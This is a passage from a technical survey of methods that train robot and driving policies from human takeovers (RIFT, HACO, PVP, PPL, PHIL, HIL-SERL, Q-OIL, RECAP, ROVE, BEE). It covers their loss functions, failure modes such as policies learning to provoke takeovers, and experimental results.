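When the supervisor stops a run, RIFT has the critic estimate the value of continuing from the state where the stop occurred. Treating the stop as the end of all reward would instead give the policy a strong reason to avoid stops, even without a penalty. In a lunar-lander test with the penalty set to zero, this effect alone made the policy avoid stops and caused its success rate to collapse.

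### What RIFT guarantees, and when it fails

If RIFT finds the exact optimum of its objective, the new policy is guaranteed to have a lower takeover rate than the prior, unless the prior's rate was already as low as possible. This is because the objective penalizes any move away from the prior, so the optimum can differ from the prior only if it has fewer takeovers. The guarantee does not cover success at the task.

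Rewarding varied behaviour gives no such guarantee. In the three-action example, with a weight of 1 on variety, the best policy would swerve 15.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the prior and 3.9% for RIFT with ω = 1.

Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT on the lunar lander task with supervisors who broke the theory's assumptions. Some reacted a fixed number of steps late, some missed problems, and some stopped good runs at random. The table gives the rate of successful landings.

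| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Delay of 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
| Delay of 32 steps | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops about 80% of good runs | 47% | 92% |
| Wrongly stops about 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

Missed problems did little damage because they only weakened the penalty. Needless stops were more harmful because they also kept the policy from experiencing the rest of the run. Some of RIFT's robustness probably comes from the prior, which still provides guidance when the supervisor's signals are poor.

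In another test, the supervisor stopped the craft for descending the way the expert did. This violates the assumption in RLIF's theorem that the supervisor would never interrupt the expert's policy. RIFT still learned to land by approaching more slowly than either the expert or the prior. If the first attempt failed, it sometimes circled back to try again.

RIFT needs a prior that contains information about the task beyond what the takeovers reveal. The researchers showed this by using a policy trained from scratch on the takeover penalty alone as the prior. It landed successfully in nearly half its attempts, but RIFT hardly improved it. If the prior gives all actions equal probability, RIFT's objective is the same as RLIF's. RIFT can also produce unsafe policies when the supervisor overlooks an important danger. When the supervisor monitored only the craft's horizontal movement, some policies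 trained with RIFT crashed into the ground.

The comparison with RLIF also leaves out part of the original method. Supervisors in these tests could only make emergency stops. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, supervisors could also drive the system back to a good state, which gave RLIF examples of how to continue.

No human supervised RIFT. Pronovost and colleagues chose simulation so they could control exactly when stops occurred, and their simulated supervisor usually judged actions with the value function of an optimal policy. The lunar-lander training ran for 2.5 million steps, which would take 69 hours at ten steps a second. The simulated supervisor's fixed delays and random errors are also simpler than a human's, and RIFT has not been tested with a supervisor whose standards shift with experience or with trust in the robot.

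## Ranking the human's action above the action it replaced

A takeover penalty marks behaviour that went wrong but doesn't show which action would have been better. If the log also records what the policy proposed while the human was driving, each step of the recovery segment provides a pair of actions for the same state, the human's and the policy's. The drifting-car log has 15 of these pairs, at steps 50 to 64. Several methods train a policy to prefer the human's action in each pair. One research group developed most of these methods and tested them mainly in driving simulators.

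### HACO

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, introduced HACO, which trains a policy to maximise

Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) − Q_int(s, a).

The first term is a proxy value, which works like an ordinary value function but is not based on a task reward. The second term rewards varied behaviour, so that the policy explores whatever the human allows. The third is the expected total cost of future takeovers.

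The proxy value comes from minimising

(y − Q(s, a_executed))² + g(s) · (Q(s, a_policy) − Q(s, a_human)),

where y = γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)], and a′ is the policy's choice in the next state, s′. The second part applies only when the human is in control (g = 1). It raises the value of the human's action and lowers that of the policy's. The first part applies to all 65 steps and carries these values back to earlier ones.

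HACO assigns a cost only to the first step of a takeover, which is step 50 in the log. The cost is one minus the cosine similarity of the policy's action and the human's, so it increases with the angle between them. Suppose the policy's steering and acceleration are (0.1, 0.5). If the human steers away but keeps accelerating, with (−0.3, 0.4), the cost is 0.33. If the human brakes as well, with (−0.3, −0.4), it is 1.90. The cost is zero when the two actions differ only in size, even if one is a gentle turn and the other a violent one.

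Li and colleagues chose this measure because people react late. By the time the human takes over, the policy may already be steering back correctly, and a fixed cost would penalize it anyway. With a fixed cost of 1, the trained car never left its starting point. With no takeover cost, it drove straight for the edge of the road. They concluded that the policy had learned to provoke takeovers because these led to the human's actions, which had high values. Both versions had a success rate of zero, though each was trained only once.

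Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Human as AI Mentor*, built a similar method that also penalizes disturbing the traffic behind, for example by braking suddenly.

### Fixed targets instead of an open-ended gap

HACO's comparison term has no natural stopping point, because a wider gap between the two values always lowers the loss. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give each action a fixed target instead. Their method, PVP, dates from 2023 and minimises

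g(s) · [(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_policy) + 1)²] + (Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))².

At steps 50 to 64, the human's action gets a target of +1 and the policy's proposal gets −1, so these 15 steps provide 30 direct labels. Steps 0 to 49, which include the entire drift, have no direct labels and depend on the last term, which spreads values backwards. Each training batch draws equally from human-controlled and policy-controlled steps, as in IWR.

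A seemingly simpler method, giving only a reward of +1 for each human-controlled step, encourages a policy to misbehave until the human takes over. Ordinary value learning can't also give the policy's rejected action a reward of −1, because the car never carries out that action and the log doesn't include the state that would have followed. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues found that a policy trained with only the positive rewards learned nothing useful.

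PVP only partly avoids this problem. Its driving version uses the policy's own choice in place of the best action in the next state. Early in training, that choice is still wrong at step 50, so the value of step 49 moves toward −0.99. Once the policy has learned the human's response, the value of step 49 moves toward +0.99. If the policy otherwise acts as it did in the log, the value of step 30, where the drift began, moves toward 0.82. PVP therefore discourages drifting until the policy has learned to recover, and after that the outcome depends on what else is in the data. Participants were advised to drive the first one or two episodes themselves, which gave ordinary driving high values too.

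### Results in driving simulators

Both teams used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. They trained their driving agents on 50 scenes and tested them on 50 others without a supervisor. The table combines the HACO paper's result with Peng and colleagues' later tests, in which people controlled the car with different devices. SAC is a reinforcement learning algorithm that received a hand-written reward and no human help.

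| Method and device | Human-controlled steps | All steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, wheel (original) | 8,316 | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
| HACO, wheel (later test) | 21,200 | 40,000 | 42 | 1.45 | 36% |
| HACO, keyboard | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 1.65 | 14% |
| HACO, gamepad | 28,400 | 40,000 | 55 | 1.97 | 0% |
| PVP, wheel | 10,300 | 40,000 | 12 | 1.54 | 81% |
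| PVP, keyboard | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |
| PVP, gamepad | 7,400 | 40,000 | 21 | 1.31 | 92% |
| SAC | None | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |

HACO's original training took about 50 minutes, and PVP's took about an hour with the gamepad. Human supervision cut crashes during training by a factor of at least 20 compared with SAC. In testing, however, SAC's trained policies had fewer crashes per run than any of the others, and about half as many as PVP's with the wheel.

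HACO did much worse in the later tests, even with a wheel. Peng and colleagues attribute its failure with the gamepad to people pushing the stick to its limits. HACO sets no bound on values, so it keeps reinforcing these extreme actions. This doesn't fully explain the gap between 83% and 36% with the wheel, so HACO's original result may depend on the particular supervisor or on details of the set-up. All three of HACO's inventors also worked on PVP, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause.

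PVP's success rate with the keyboard fell from 86% to 22% without the term that spreads values backwards. In CARLA, another driving simulator, replacing the fixed targets with a HACO-style comparison reduced success from 73% to 27%. Adding the simulator's own reward did not help in either simulator. The researchers ran each of these variants once and reported results for the best saved version of every policy.

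The two papers' CARLA results are not comparable. Li and colleagues trained HACO in one town and tested it in another. After 8,000 steps, or about ten minutes, it succeeded in 35% of test runs. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached the same rate after 500,000 steps but had 81 safety violations per run, compared with HACO's 12. Peng and colleagues trained and tested PVP in the same town, where it succeeded in 73% of test runs within half an hour. Humans controlled 6,600 of its 24,000 steps. In that test, IWR reached 60%, HG-DAgger 47% and HACO 40%.

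### Two physical robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) adapted PVP for physical robots in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. Their version, PVP4Real, adds an imitation loss, −log π(a_human | s), which keeps the policy close to the human's actions.

The robots were a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a four-wheeled delivery robot. Each policy trained from scratch for 2,000 steps at five steps a second, which took about seven minutes of supervision and less than 15 minutes in all. In one task, the delivery robot learned to travel down a corridor using only colour and depth images. The table compares its policy with behaviour cloning from about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations, with 20 attempts at each test.

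| Corridor test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

In the other task, both robots learned to follow a person. The Go2 succeeded in every attempt, even when the person turned sharply, which never happened in training. The cloned policy failed on every sharp turn because it could not recover after losing sight of the person.

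This is good evidence that takeovers can train a physical robot quickly, but not that ranking in particular helps, because the only baseline on the robots was behaviour cloning. HG-DAgger would also have shown the policy how to get out of unfamiliar situations, and the experiment can't separate that benefit from the effect of ranking.

### Copying a comparison to predicted states

PVP labels only states that the human drove through. If the human takes over early, the car never reaches the dangerous positions the policy was heading for, so those positions get no labels. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a short forecast to supply the missing labels.

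Their method, PPL, predicts where the car would go if it repeated the policy's proposed action for ten steps, or one second. The supervisor sees this path on the screen and takes over if it leads to trouble. PPL assumes that the human's action would also be better than the policy's in the first L predicted states. With L = 4, each human-controlled step yields five comparisons, one in the actual state and four in predicted ones. The drifting-car log would supply 75 comparisons instead of 15.

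For each comparison, PPL adds the loss

−log σ(β log π(a_human | s) − β log π(a_policy | s)),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the human's action becomes more probable relative to the policy's. This resembles the preference training that developers use for language models, and it requires no value function. PPL also imitates the human's actions in the states where the human chose them.

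A correction that works now may be wrong half a second later. If the supervisor steers gently away from the edge at step 50, a car that had drifted for five more steps might need a sharper turn or hard braking. Cai and colleagues express this trade-off in a bound on how far the policy falls short of the human:

J(human) − J(policy) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist).

J is the expected total reward, and ε is the error left after training. δ_pref measures how much the copied comparisons differ from those the human would have given, and it grows with L. δ_dist measures how much the states in the comparisons differ from those the policy visits, and it shrinks as L grows. In MetaDrive, success peaked at L = 4.

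With human supervisors, PPL succeeded in 76% of test runs after 10,000 steps of training, which took 12 minutes. PVP reached 46%, IWR 23%, HACO 11% and EIL 1%. People controlled 2,900 of the steps with PPL and 4,900 with PVP. When a trained network replaced the human supervisors and used the same takeover rule for every method, PPL reached 80% after 6,000 steps and PVP reached 56% after 10,000. PPL's lead therefore doesn't depend on people responding to the displayed path.

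Further tests with the simulated supervisor show where the gain comes from.

| What PPL learned from | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the human's actions where they occurred | 42% |
| Imitation of those actions in the predicted states | 36% |
| Comparisons only | 4% |
| Comparisons and imitation (full method) | 81% |

Copying the human's action into predicted states did not help unless it was paired with the rejected action. The comparisons were almost useless on their own, probably because they favour one action over another without keeping the policy close to sensible driving.

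*TakeAD* (2025) also puts imitation before comparison. It starts with a pretrained end-to-end driving model, which turns sensor data into a driving plan. It first trains the model to imitate the expert's takeovers, so that the model can cope with the states in which they occur, and then ranks the expert's action above the model's output. It also adjusts the loss to avoid needless updates once the expert's action is the most probable. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses takeover data to train a driving VLA further.

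### Correcting a plan before the robot carries it out

PPL's forecast assumes that the policy repeats one action. Many robot policies plan a sequence of actions, so a supervisor can inspect the actual plan. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHIL, a system in which the operator wears a headset that shows the arm's planned path in the physical workspace, and takes over before an expected mistake.

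The policy plans 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of movement, and replans every ten steps, even while the human has control. PHIL pairs each rejected plan with the next 30 actions the robot carries out from the same state. It treats the last plan displayed before the operator returns control as acceptable, since the operator was willing to let the robot continue.

With these settings and plans at steps 50 and 60, the takeover in the drifting-car log would yield only one comparison. The plan from step 60 would still be on display at the handback, so it would count as accepted. PHIL would compare the plan from step 50 with what the car did from step 50 to step 79, if the recording ran that long. The policy controls the car for the last 15 of those 30 steps, so half of the behaviour on the preferred side of a comparison can come from the policy.

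Diffusion policies and VLAs do not readily give the probability of a plan, so PHIL uses the policy's ordinary imitation loss, ℓ, as a substitute:

−log σ(β[ℓ(rejected plan) − ℓ(executed actions)]).

It also keeps training on the original demonstrations.

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on a real robot arm with tasks such as folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot. Each policy learned from five episodes of corrections. Averaged over tasks and numbers of demonstrations, PHIL raised the success rate of a diffusion policy to 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a VLA, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%. But HG-DAgger learned from ordinary, late corrections, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of PHIL's training method from the effect of earlier corrections.

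The researchers separated the two using the diffusion policies with the fewest demonstrations. The table averages their results over four tasks, with 25 attempts at each.

| Corrections | Copying them (HG-DAgger) | Ranking them (PHIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Five late episodes | 37% | 31% |
| Five early episodes | 40% | 54% |
| Two early and three late | 52% | 12% |

Early correction made little difference to copying, and ranking helped only when the corrections were early. The most surprising results came from mixing early and late corrections. Copying the mixed data worked almost as well as PHIL at its best, but ranking it was worse than ranking either kind alone on every task. Jiang and colleagues do not explain why ranking did worse. Perhaps early corrections favour continuing the task and late ones favour backing away, and five episodes are too few for the policy to learn when each applies.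 An operator who sometimes notices problems late could seriously harm a policy trained with PHIL.

Robots trained on early corrections also made fewer recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. Across 120 successful episodes with HG-DAgger, the researchers counted 214 such movements after training on late corrections and 21 after training on early ones.

### When the human's action is not better

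All these methods assume that the human's action is the better one in each pair. In the eight-person study described earlier, a reference value function rated the human's action higher in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

PVP can still rank actions correctly when the human makes random mistakes. Suppose the same two actions keep recurring in similar states, and the human chooses the better one in 60% of pairs. PVP's squared losses then give the better action a value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the worse one −0.2. The order is still right, but the values are only a fifth as large as they would be if the human were always right. If the human were right in 51.8% of pairs, the better action's value would be only about 0.04, and other errors in the value function could easily exceed that.

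Supervisors' consistent habits do not cancel out in this way. Li and colleagues report that their supervisors usually intervened by slowing the car, and that HACO's policy learned to drive slowly and give way too often at junctions.

The policy's proposal may also be good. By step 60 the drifting car is nearly back in its lane, and the policy might propose steering by 3° where the human steers by 4°. PVP still labels the policy's action −1 and the human's +1, although the human has kept control to finish the recovery and has not necessarily rejected the policy's proposal. PHIL removes one such case by treating the last plan before the handback as accepted, but it treats every earlier plan in the takeover as rejected.

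Luo and colleagues systematically varied the supervisor's skill for RLIF, but none of the papers on HACO, PVP, PVP4Real and PPL did. Li and colleagues varied the style of supervision for HACO, and in a single run its success rate fell from 83% to 40% when people took over less often and drove for longer each time.

Peng and colleagues write that poor human behaviour will damage PVP's learning. The accompanying proof covers something else, the number of undesired actions while the human and the policy share control. Its discounted total is at most

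(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ),

where κ is the rate at which the human fails to stop an undesired action, ε is the human's own error rate, and ψ is the share of steps under human control. With κ = 0.001, ε = 0.01, ψ = 0.37 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.47. This describes safety during training and gives no guarantee about the policy that comes out of it.

The simulated supervisors were also imperfect, which offers some indirect evidence. PVP4Real's supervisor in MetaDrive succeeded in about 80% of its runs, and PVP4Real still outperformed HACO and EIL. PPL came close to its supervisors' performance but did not exceed it.

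| Task | Supervisor's success rate | PPL's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 83% | 80% |
| Wiping a table | 84% | 80% |
| Fitting a ring over a peg | 60% | 51% |

RLIF, by contrast, far outperformed its weakest supervisors in simulation. PPL and PVP4Real both include an imitation loss, which pulls the policy toward the human's actions even when a better action exists. The supervisors in the driving tests also took over by a fixed rule, so the tests included some poor driving but none of the hesitation and inconsistency that people show in deciding when to step in.

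## Guiding reinforcement learning toward a task reward with takeovers

A penalty for takeovers doesn't specify the task, and a policy that imitates its supervisor seldom does much better than the supervisor. A reward for completing the task can remove both limits, because the robot earns nothing by waiting and earns more for actions better than the human's. But the robot may not find the reward by itself. A robot arm that is rewarded only when a memory card is fully in its slot could move randomly for hours without succeeding, and until it succeeds, the critic gets no signal about which actions are better. A supervisor can take over and guide the robot to the reward.

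Wu, Huang and colleagues applied this idea to driving in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI* (2023). They tested it with 40 people who could take over a simulated car while it learned. HIL-SERL, which later researchers often use as a baseline, applies the same idea to robot arms.

### How HIL-SERL works

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, train a new policy for each task.

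1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These train a classifier, which looks at the camera images and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The policy runs, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary. Every step goes into a second buffer, and the human-controlled steps also go into the demonstration buffer.
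4. While the robot works, an off-policy algorithm trains the critic and the policy, drawing half of each batch from each buffer.

The classifiers were usually more than 95% accurate, but an attempt can last 100 steps, and a single false alarm would reward a failure. The researchers therefore collected extra examples of situations that the classifiers got wrong.

In the drifting-car log, steps 50 to 64 would go into both buffers and steps 0 to 49 only into the second. This gives corrections extra weight. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 demonstration steps and 500 corrections, and the second buffer holds 10,000 steps, including the same 500. The algorithm would then draw each correction five times as often as each of the policy's own steps.

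HIL-SERL has no imitation loss. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so a correction affects it only through what the critic learns about the result. The discount factor also favours speed, so the policy can become faster than the person who trained it. For the memory-card task, the discount factor was 0.97 per step, at ten steps a second. An attempt that succeeds after 8.3 seconds, the average for HG-DAgger's policy, therefore has a starting value of about 0.08, compared with about 0.23 for one that succeeds after 4.8 seconds, HIL-SERL's average.

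Human control decreases over training without following a set formula. Operators took over often at first, sometimes for long stretches, to show how to complete the task from various positions. As the policy improved, they made shorter corrections, and eventually none. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when operators corrected specific problems and otherwise let it explore.

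They also warn against repeatedly using long takeovers to complete the task, especially early in training. This makes the critic overestimate values, which can destabilise training. The overestimation probably occurs because an early critic cannot yet separate the human's contribution from the policy's, so states in which the policy was failing appear to lead to success.

### What HIL-SERL achieved

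The table shows five of the tasks. HG-DAgger had the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and roughly as many takeovers.

| Task | Training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, HG-DAgger | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pushing a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
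| Fitting a car dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts at every task. On a given task, a policy that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 100 attempts. Luo and colleagues report an average success rate of 49.7% for imitation learning, but this includes two tasks in which the imitating policy learned only from demonstrations. On the ten tasks with takeovers, HG-DAgger averaged 54%.

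Removing the takeovers shows how much they contributed.

| Human data for reinforcement learning | Memory card | Dashboard panel | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Takeovers were decisive for the dashboard panel task but unnecessary for flipping, a quick movement that is hard to correct midway. Three other reinforcement learning methods, each given 200 demonstrations, reached at most 75% on the memory card task and 18% on the dashboard panel, so combining human data with a task reward is not enough on its own.

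The conditions were narrow, with the memory card's starting position varying by only 4 cm in each direction and its angle by 6 degrees. The policies coped with some disturbances, such as an experimenter forcing the gripper open, but the researchers did not test them in unstructured settings.

### A bonus for human-controlled steps

HIL-SERL's critic has to learn from rare rewards that a correction was useful. *Q-OIL* speeds this up by adding a small bonus to the reward for every human-controlled step. The bonus encourages the policy to try what the human did, but the policy can still learn a better action if that action earns enough task reward. A weak imitation loss also pushes the policy toward the human's actions.

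A bonus can easily reward the mistake that led to the takeover. Suppose a car gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, the bonus is 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the car drives straight at step 1, it reaches the goal at step 2. If it drifts at step 1, the human corrects it at step 2 and it reaches the goal at step 3. Once the policy learns to make this correction itself, the actions have these values:

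| Action | Task reward only | One critic with the bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: drive to the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2: make the correction | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Step 1: drift | 0.81 | **0.99** | 0.81 |
| Step 1: drive straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A single critic propagates the bonus from step 2 back to step 1, which gives drifting a higher value than driving straight. The policy then learns to drift to collect the bonus. HACO's policy failed in a similar way when it was trained without the penalty for takeovers.

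Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone, with the target

r + γQ_task(s′, a′),

where a′ is the policy's choice in the next state. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, has the target

r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′),

where b is the bonus on human-controlled steps and zero on all others. Both targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, which knows nothing of the bonus. The value of drifting is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, instead of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. The bonus makes the correction more attractive once the car has drifted, but it doesn't make drifting more attractive.

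The leak grows with the length of the takeover. Q-OIL used a bonus of 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.99 in most of its experiments. With these settings and a single critic, the bonuses from all 15 human-controlled steps in the drifting-car log could add up, raising the value of step 50 by 0.35 and the value of step 30, where the drift began, by 0.29. With two critics, step 50 gains only its own 0.025 and step 30 gains nothing.

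*Q-OIL* demonstrated the problem in a simple navigation task on a 20-by-20 grid. The learner reached the goal with two critics but got stuck with one, because the bonus spread to every state it had visited. In simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL's success rate was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one critic got worse as the bonus increased.

The bonus can still favour a human action over a slightly better one. Close to the goal, a bonus of 0.025 outweighs about two wasted steps. The researchers expect this bias to fade as takeovers become rarer, because steps without a bonus then make up more of the data.

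### What Q-OIL achieved

Q-OIL did best in the 48-run comparison described earlier, which used four human supervisors. Only HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other.

The researchers then trained a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. One person supervised the training, which lasted up to 10,000 steps per task. Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort. It also completed about 90% more tasks per 1,000 steps.

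In two harder tasks, the robot needed two arms to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack and to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. For both, a frozen VLA proposed the actions and a residual policy learned to adjust them. The baseline combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections, as Q-OIL does, but had no bonus.

| Task | Success, no bonus | Success, Q-OIL | Steps under human control, no bonus | Steps under human control, Q-OIL |
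|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag assembly | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Coffee pouring | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bag task had 30 test attempts per method, so luck in testing cannot explain 15 successes against none. Luck in training might still explain the difference, since each method appears to have been trained only once. Without the bonus, the robot usually picked up the bottle but never got it into the pocket. Coffee pouring had ten attempts per method, so a difference of four successes could easily be chance.

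Q-OIL's advantage also depended on the supervisor's skill. In simulation, most methods did well when the supervisor never failed at the task, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors.

### Why HIL-SERL succeeded in one paper and failed in another

HIL-SERL trained for much longer in its own tests than in the comparison with human supervisors. It took 32,000 steps to learn the memory-card task and 21,000 to learn to install a solid-state drive, roughly two to four times the comparison's limits. The baselines also had some success when *Q-OIL* gave them extra steps on one real-robot task.

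How much the task varies also seems to matter. In the eight-person study of takeovers, participants trained robots with HIL-SERL in runs that averaged about 8,300 steps, yet the finished policies succeeded in roughly 70–80% of attempts. The arm and the goal started in the same place every time. In the later comparison, the arm's starting position varied, and HIL-SERL failed with a similar number of steps.

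The tasks also differed in length. An attempt at the memory-card task lasted at most 100 steps and began with the card already in the gripper. The longer of the two simulated tasks took about 400 steps and required the robot to grasp the object first.

Supervision may have contributed, since Luo and colleagues deliberately used brief, specific corrections, whereas many corrections in the eight-person study were slow or counterproductive. No experiment has varied the supervisors while keeping the task and budget fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

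A small budget is a weaker explanation for RLIF's failure, because RLIF learned its own short peg task in about 20 minutes. But RLIF ignores the task reward, so it gains nothing extra when it succeeds.

HIL-SERL failed even more clearly in *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026). It never succeeded at hanging up a snack packet after 90 episodes or at placing a simulated bowl on a plate after 45, and operators had to control the robot for more than 90% of the steps. The researchers point out that the tasks involved up to a minute of continuous control and that HIL-SERL's policy started from scratch. Their own method started from a VLA that had already learned each task from 200 to 900 demonstrations, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of pretraining than of how each method uses takeovers.

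### Labelling corrections for a pretrained policy

A VLA that already succeeds some of the time doesn't need a human to help it find the first reward. But VLAs that use flow matching are harder to train by reinforcement learning, because many algorithms need the probability of each action, which these models do not readily provide. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *π∗0.6* by training on labelled examples. Their method, RECAP, comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

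Each step costs 1 until the task succeeds, and failure brings a large extra penalty. The value function therefore predicts roughly how many steps remain, with a minus sign. Before rescaling, the advantage of a stretch of N steps is

A = −N + V(s_{t+N}) − V(s_t).

Suppose the value function predicts 100 remaining steps. If it predicts 85 after ten more steps, the advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, so the robot did better than expected. If it predicts 95, the advantage is −5.

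RECAP adds "Advantage: positive" to the VLA's input for actions whose advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. The VLA learns to reproduce both kinds of action, each conditioned on its label. When the robot is working, the VLA always receives the positive label, which steers it toward the better behaviour.

Amin and colleagues give human corrections the positive label regardless of their advantage, because they assume that experts always provide good corrections. They acknowledge that this is not strictly true. Taking over disrupts the task, and even experts vary in quality and cannot easily improve details such as speed. The researchers therefore rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own attempts to refine the rest.

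The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. Training on the robots' experience more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and for varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For box assembly, each of two rounds included 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

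These results do not isolate the effect of takeovers, because no test compared training with and without them on the same task. Takeovers were not always necessary. Without them, two rounds of 300 attempts raised the rate of folding T-shirts and shorts by 50%. In another such test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, succeeding in 97% of attempts from a starting position in which the original policy often failed.

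### Corrections of mixed quality

*ROVE* uses the same kind of labels on a humanoid robot. Operators often hesitate after taking over, so the critic also evaluates their actions.

ROVE divides a takeover into an adaptation stage, while the operator adjusts to the robot's pose, and a recovery stage, which begins when the task starts to progress steadily. It places a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, so everything before that point counts as leading to failure, even if the human goes on to complete the task. If the driver in the example hesitated until step 54, the penalty would go at step 54. The drift and the hesitation would have low values, and the values of steps 55 to 64 would depend on how well the recovery went. Like Q-OIL's second critic, this keeps the human's success from raising the value of the policy's mistake.

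RECAP has no such penalty. If a human rescues an attempt and it ends in success, the earlier mistake counts only as a delay.

The placement of ROVE's penalty may matter. In one test, success at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50% when the researchers moved the penalty to the start of the takeover, but that is a difference of only three successes in 20 attempts.

Some recoveries from a given state are quick and others slow. An ordinary critic learns their average value, whereas ROVE's critic weights underestimates by 0.7 and overestimates by 0.3. If half the recoveries are worth −100 and half −300, the average is −200 but ROVE's estimate is −160. The higher estimate raises the standard for a good recovery. ROVE gives the positive label only to the 30% of action sequences with the highest advantages, whoever performed them.

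For each task, the critic also learned from 180 videos of people attempting it with their own hands, half of which showed failures. These videos contain no robot actions, so they could not train the policy directly, but they helped the critic recognise partial progress.

Over three rounds of training, each adding 69 to 104 episodes, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. ROVE also had a higher average success rate than the researchers' own version of RECAP. The two methods differ in both how they train the critic and how they label corrections, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from dropping the assumption that corrections are good.

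### Consistent and inconsistent corrections

A correction can be reliable in some respects but not others. Someone plugging in a charger, for example, may always lower it the same way but twist their wrist differently each time. BEE, the method from Zhao and colleagues, learns which aspects of the corrections are consistent and restricts the policy only in those.

A frozen VLA proposes an action, and a residual policy adjusts it. A separate correction model learns how a human would change the same proposal. For each dimension of the action, such as one joint's movement, it predicts an average correction and a standard deviation, σ. Adding the average to the VLA's proposal gives the predicted human action, â. BEE then looks for high-value actions, a, that satisfy

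(1/D) Σ (a_i − â_i)² / σ_i² ≤ 0.3,

where D is the number of dimensions. If the policy differs from the predicted human action by 0.1 in two dimensions, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, the terms in the sum are 1 and 0.11. The same deviation therefore counts nine times as much where people are more consistent. On the phone-charging task, the spread of human corrections did vary about threefold between joints.

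BEE penalizes exceeding the limit rather than forbidding it, and learns how strong the penalty should be in each state. Another term keeps the action close to the VLA's proposal.

The table compares BEE with the VLA alone and with RLT, which also adjusts a frozen VLA's actions. When a human takes over, RLT logs the correction instead of the VLA's proposal, while BEE logs both.

| Task | Success, VLA alone | Success, RLT | Success, BEE | Steps under human control, RLT | Steps under human control, BEE |
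|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90% | 58% | 100% | 23% | 12% |
| Snack hanging | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62% | 17% |
| Cloth aligning | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 65% |
| Bowl placing (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% | 26% | 27% |

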